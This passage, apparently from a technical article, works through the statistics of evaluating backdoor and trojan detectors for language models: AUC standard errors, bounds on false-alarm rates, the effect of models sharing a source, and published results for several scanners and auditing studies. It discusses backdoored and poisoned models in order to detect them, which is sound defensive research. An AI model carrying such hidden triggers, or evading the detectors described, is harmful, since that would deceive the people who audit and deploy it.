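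Sheshadri and colleagues built the set to test auditing, in which an investigator (here an AI agent with various tools) tries to work out what is wrong with a model. Their results still matter for trojan sets because the team varied the training method. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations, and better adversarial training made auditing harder. An evaluator who used only one of these methods would have misjudged how well the tools work.

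### What a small set can show

An AUC from a few models is a rough estimate. Hanley and McNeil published the usual formula for its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, in 1982. For an AUC of $A$ measured on $n_T$ trojaned and $n_C$ clean models, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_T-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_C-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_T\,n_C}}$$

with

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

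$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random trojaned models both score above one random clean model, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random trojaned model scores above two random clean ones. The formula includes both terms because each model appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. For example, a single clean model with an unusually high score puts several pairs in the wrong order.

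At an AUC of 0.9, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. With six models of each kind, the numerator is 0.344 and the denominator is 36, which gives a standard error of about 0.10. The table compares this with two larger sets. Its last column shows how high the true false-alarm rate could be, at 95% confidence, if the detector raised no false alarms on the clean models.

| Models of each kind | TrojAI test set of this size | Standard error at AUC 0.9 | Approximate 95% range | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
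|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | language models, April 2024 | 0.10 | 0.71 to 1 | 39% |
| 72 | images, August 2020 | 0.027 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 4% |
| 240 | reviews, April 2021 | 0.015 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 1.2% |

The October 2024 test set would be close to the middle row if half of its 136 models were clean.

For larger sets, the standard error at this AUC is roughly $0.225/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of models of each kind, so halving the error requires four times as many models.

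The formula breaks down at an AUC of 1, where it gives a standard error of zero. Several detectors reached an AUC of 1 on the April 2024 test set. Random scores would separate six clean from six trojaned models perfectly only once in 924 tries, so these detectors' scores were almost certainly not random. But their true AUC might be well below 1. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with a true AUC of 0.78 would still separate the models in this test perfectly about 5% of the time.

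The false-alarm column comes from a simpler calculation. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, the chance that it flags none of $n$ independent ones is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$f=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This is 39% for six models and close to $3/n$ for large $n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 clean models without a single false alarm. Low rates matter because a company that scans 1,000 clean models with a false-alarm rate of 4% will have to investigate about 40 false alarms.

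#### Recent results with these margins

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* is among the more thoroughly tested scanners for language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

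The scanner detected 88% of the 41 poisoned models, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 96%. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. Testing 28 more clean models, to match the 41 poisoned ones, would lower that limit to 7% if there were still no false alarms. The clean models were therefore the weaker part of the test, even though they are no harder to fine-tune than poisoned ones. The same paper warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and testing more models with fixed outputs would not show how often that happens.

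*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that uses no reference models. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the fine-tuned weights, without running the suspect model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Given these results, the true success rate for similar backdoors is probably at least 81%.

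Khilar correctly counts independent backdoors rather than checkpoints. But finding a trigger in a model known to have one is easier than deciding whether a model has one. The method ranks tokens, and some token comes first even for a clean model. To turn the method into a detector, someone has to test a set of clean fine-tuned models and show that their top scores are usually lower.

#### Comparing two detectors

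Evaluators often want to know which of two detectors is better. With 72 clean and 72 trojaned models, the standard error is 0.019 for an AUC of 0.95 and 0.027 for an AUC of 0.90. If the two detectors had run on separate sets, the standard error of the difference would be 0.033, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

Running both detectors on the same models makes the comparison more precise, because both will tend to do worse on the same models. If the errors of the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.024, just under half the gap between the AUCs. With six models of each kind, a comparison between good detectors is almost useless.

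### Why models from one source count for less

These calculations assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence, but some models in the April 2024 training set are not. Of the seven trojaned models that Bhasin and colleagues examined from that set, two had the same triggers as two others. The detector found 69 candidate phrases in each model of one pair and kept 11, and found 112 in each model of the other pair and kept 67. The alternative version of the detector also gave identical counts within each pair, so the seven models provided only as much evidence about this detector as five would.

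Besides occasionally sharing a trigger, models fine-tuned from one source share whatever the source had already memorised, because they start with the same weights and usually train on similar text. For example, a scanner might mistake a common software licence for a trigger. It would then probably flag every clean model in the set if the source had memorised the licence, and none if it had not. A set of 72 clean models from one source therefore tests for this mistake little better than a single model does.

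A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If a set of $n$ models has $m$ models from each source, and the correlation between the detector's errors on two models from the same source is $\rho$, the effective number of models is about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Take 72 clean models, 12 from each of six sources. The table shows how much evidence "no false alarms" would provide at different correlations.

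| Correlation within a source | Effective number of clean models | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

In the last row, the 72 models provide no more information than the six clean models of April 2024. Nobody has published a good estimate of $\rho$ for the TrojAI language models, and $\rho$ will differ between detectors. Evaluators could estimate it from the published scores if a round covered enough sources.

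Whether fine-tuned versions of the same base model count as separate evidence depends on which models the detector will be used to check. If a company only checks fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, it can count separately trained versions as separate evidence, because the next model it checks will have the same base. It can't do this if it also wants to check next year's models, which may have a different base.

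AUC has the same problem. Suppose a detector's true AUC differs from one source model to another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a set uses $k$ sources, the standard error for a model from a new source's family is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{k}+\text{SE}^2}$$

when the evaluator is estimating the average over all such sources. With two sources and 72 models of each kind, this comes to 0.044. Raising the number to 240 of each kind only reduces it to 0.038, and no number of extra models from the same two sources could bring it below 0.035. With ten sources, 72 models of each kind are enough for about 0.03.

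For language models, the easiest way to enlarge a set is to train more adapters for the same base model, but this is also the least informative way. A thousand adapters for one base model fit on a laptop, whereas each new base model requires a download of many gigabytes, a working training set-up, and its own set of clean controls. An evaluator who already has about 70 models of each kind from two sources would learn more from a few dozen models from new sources than from several hundred more adapters.
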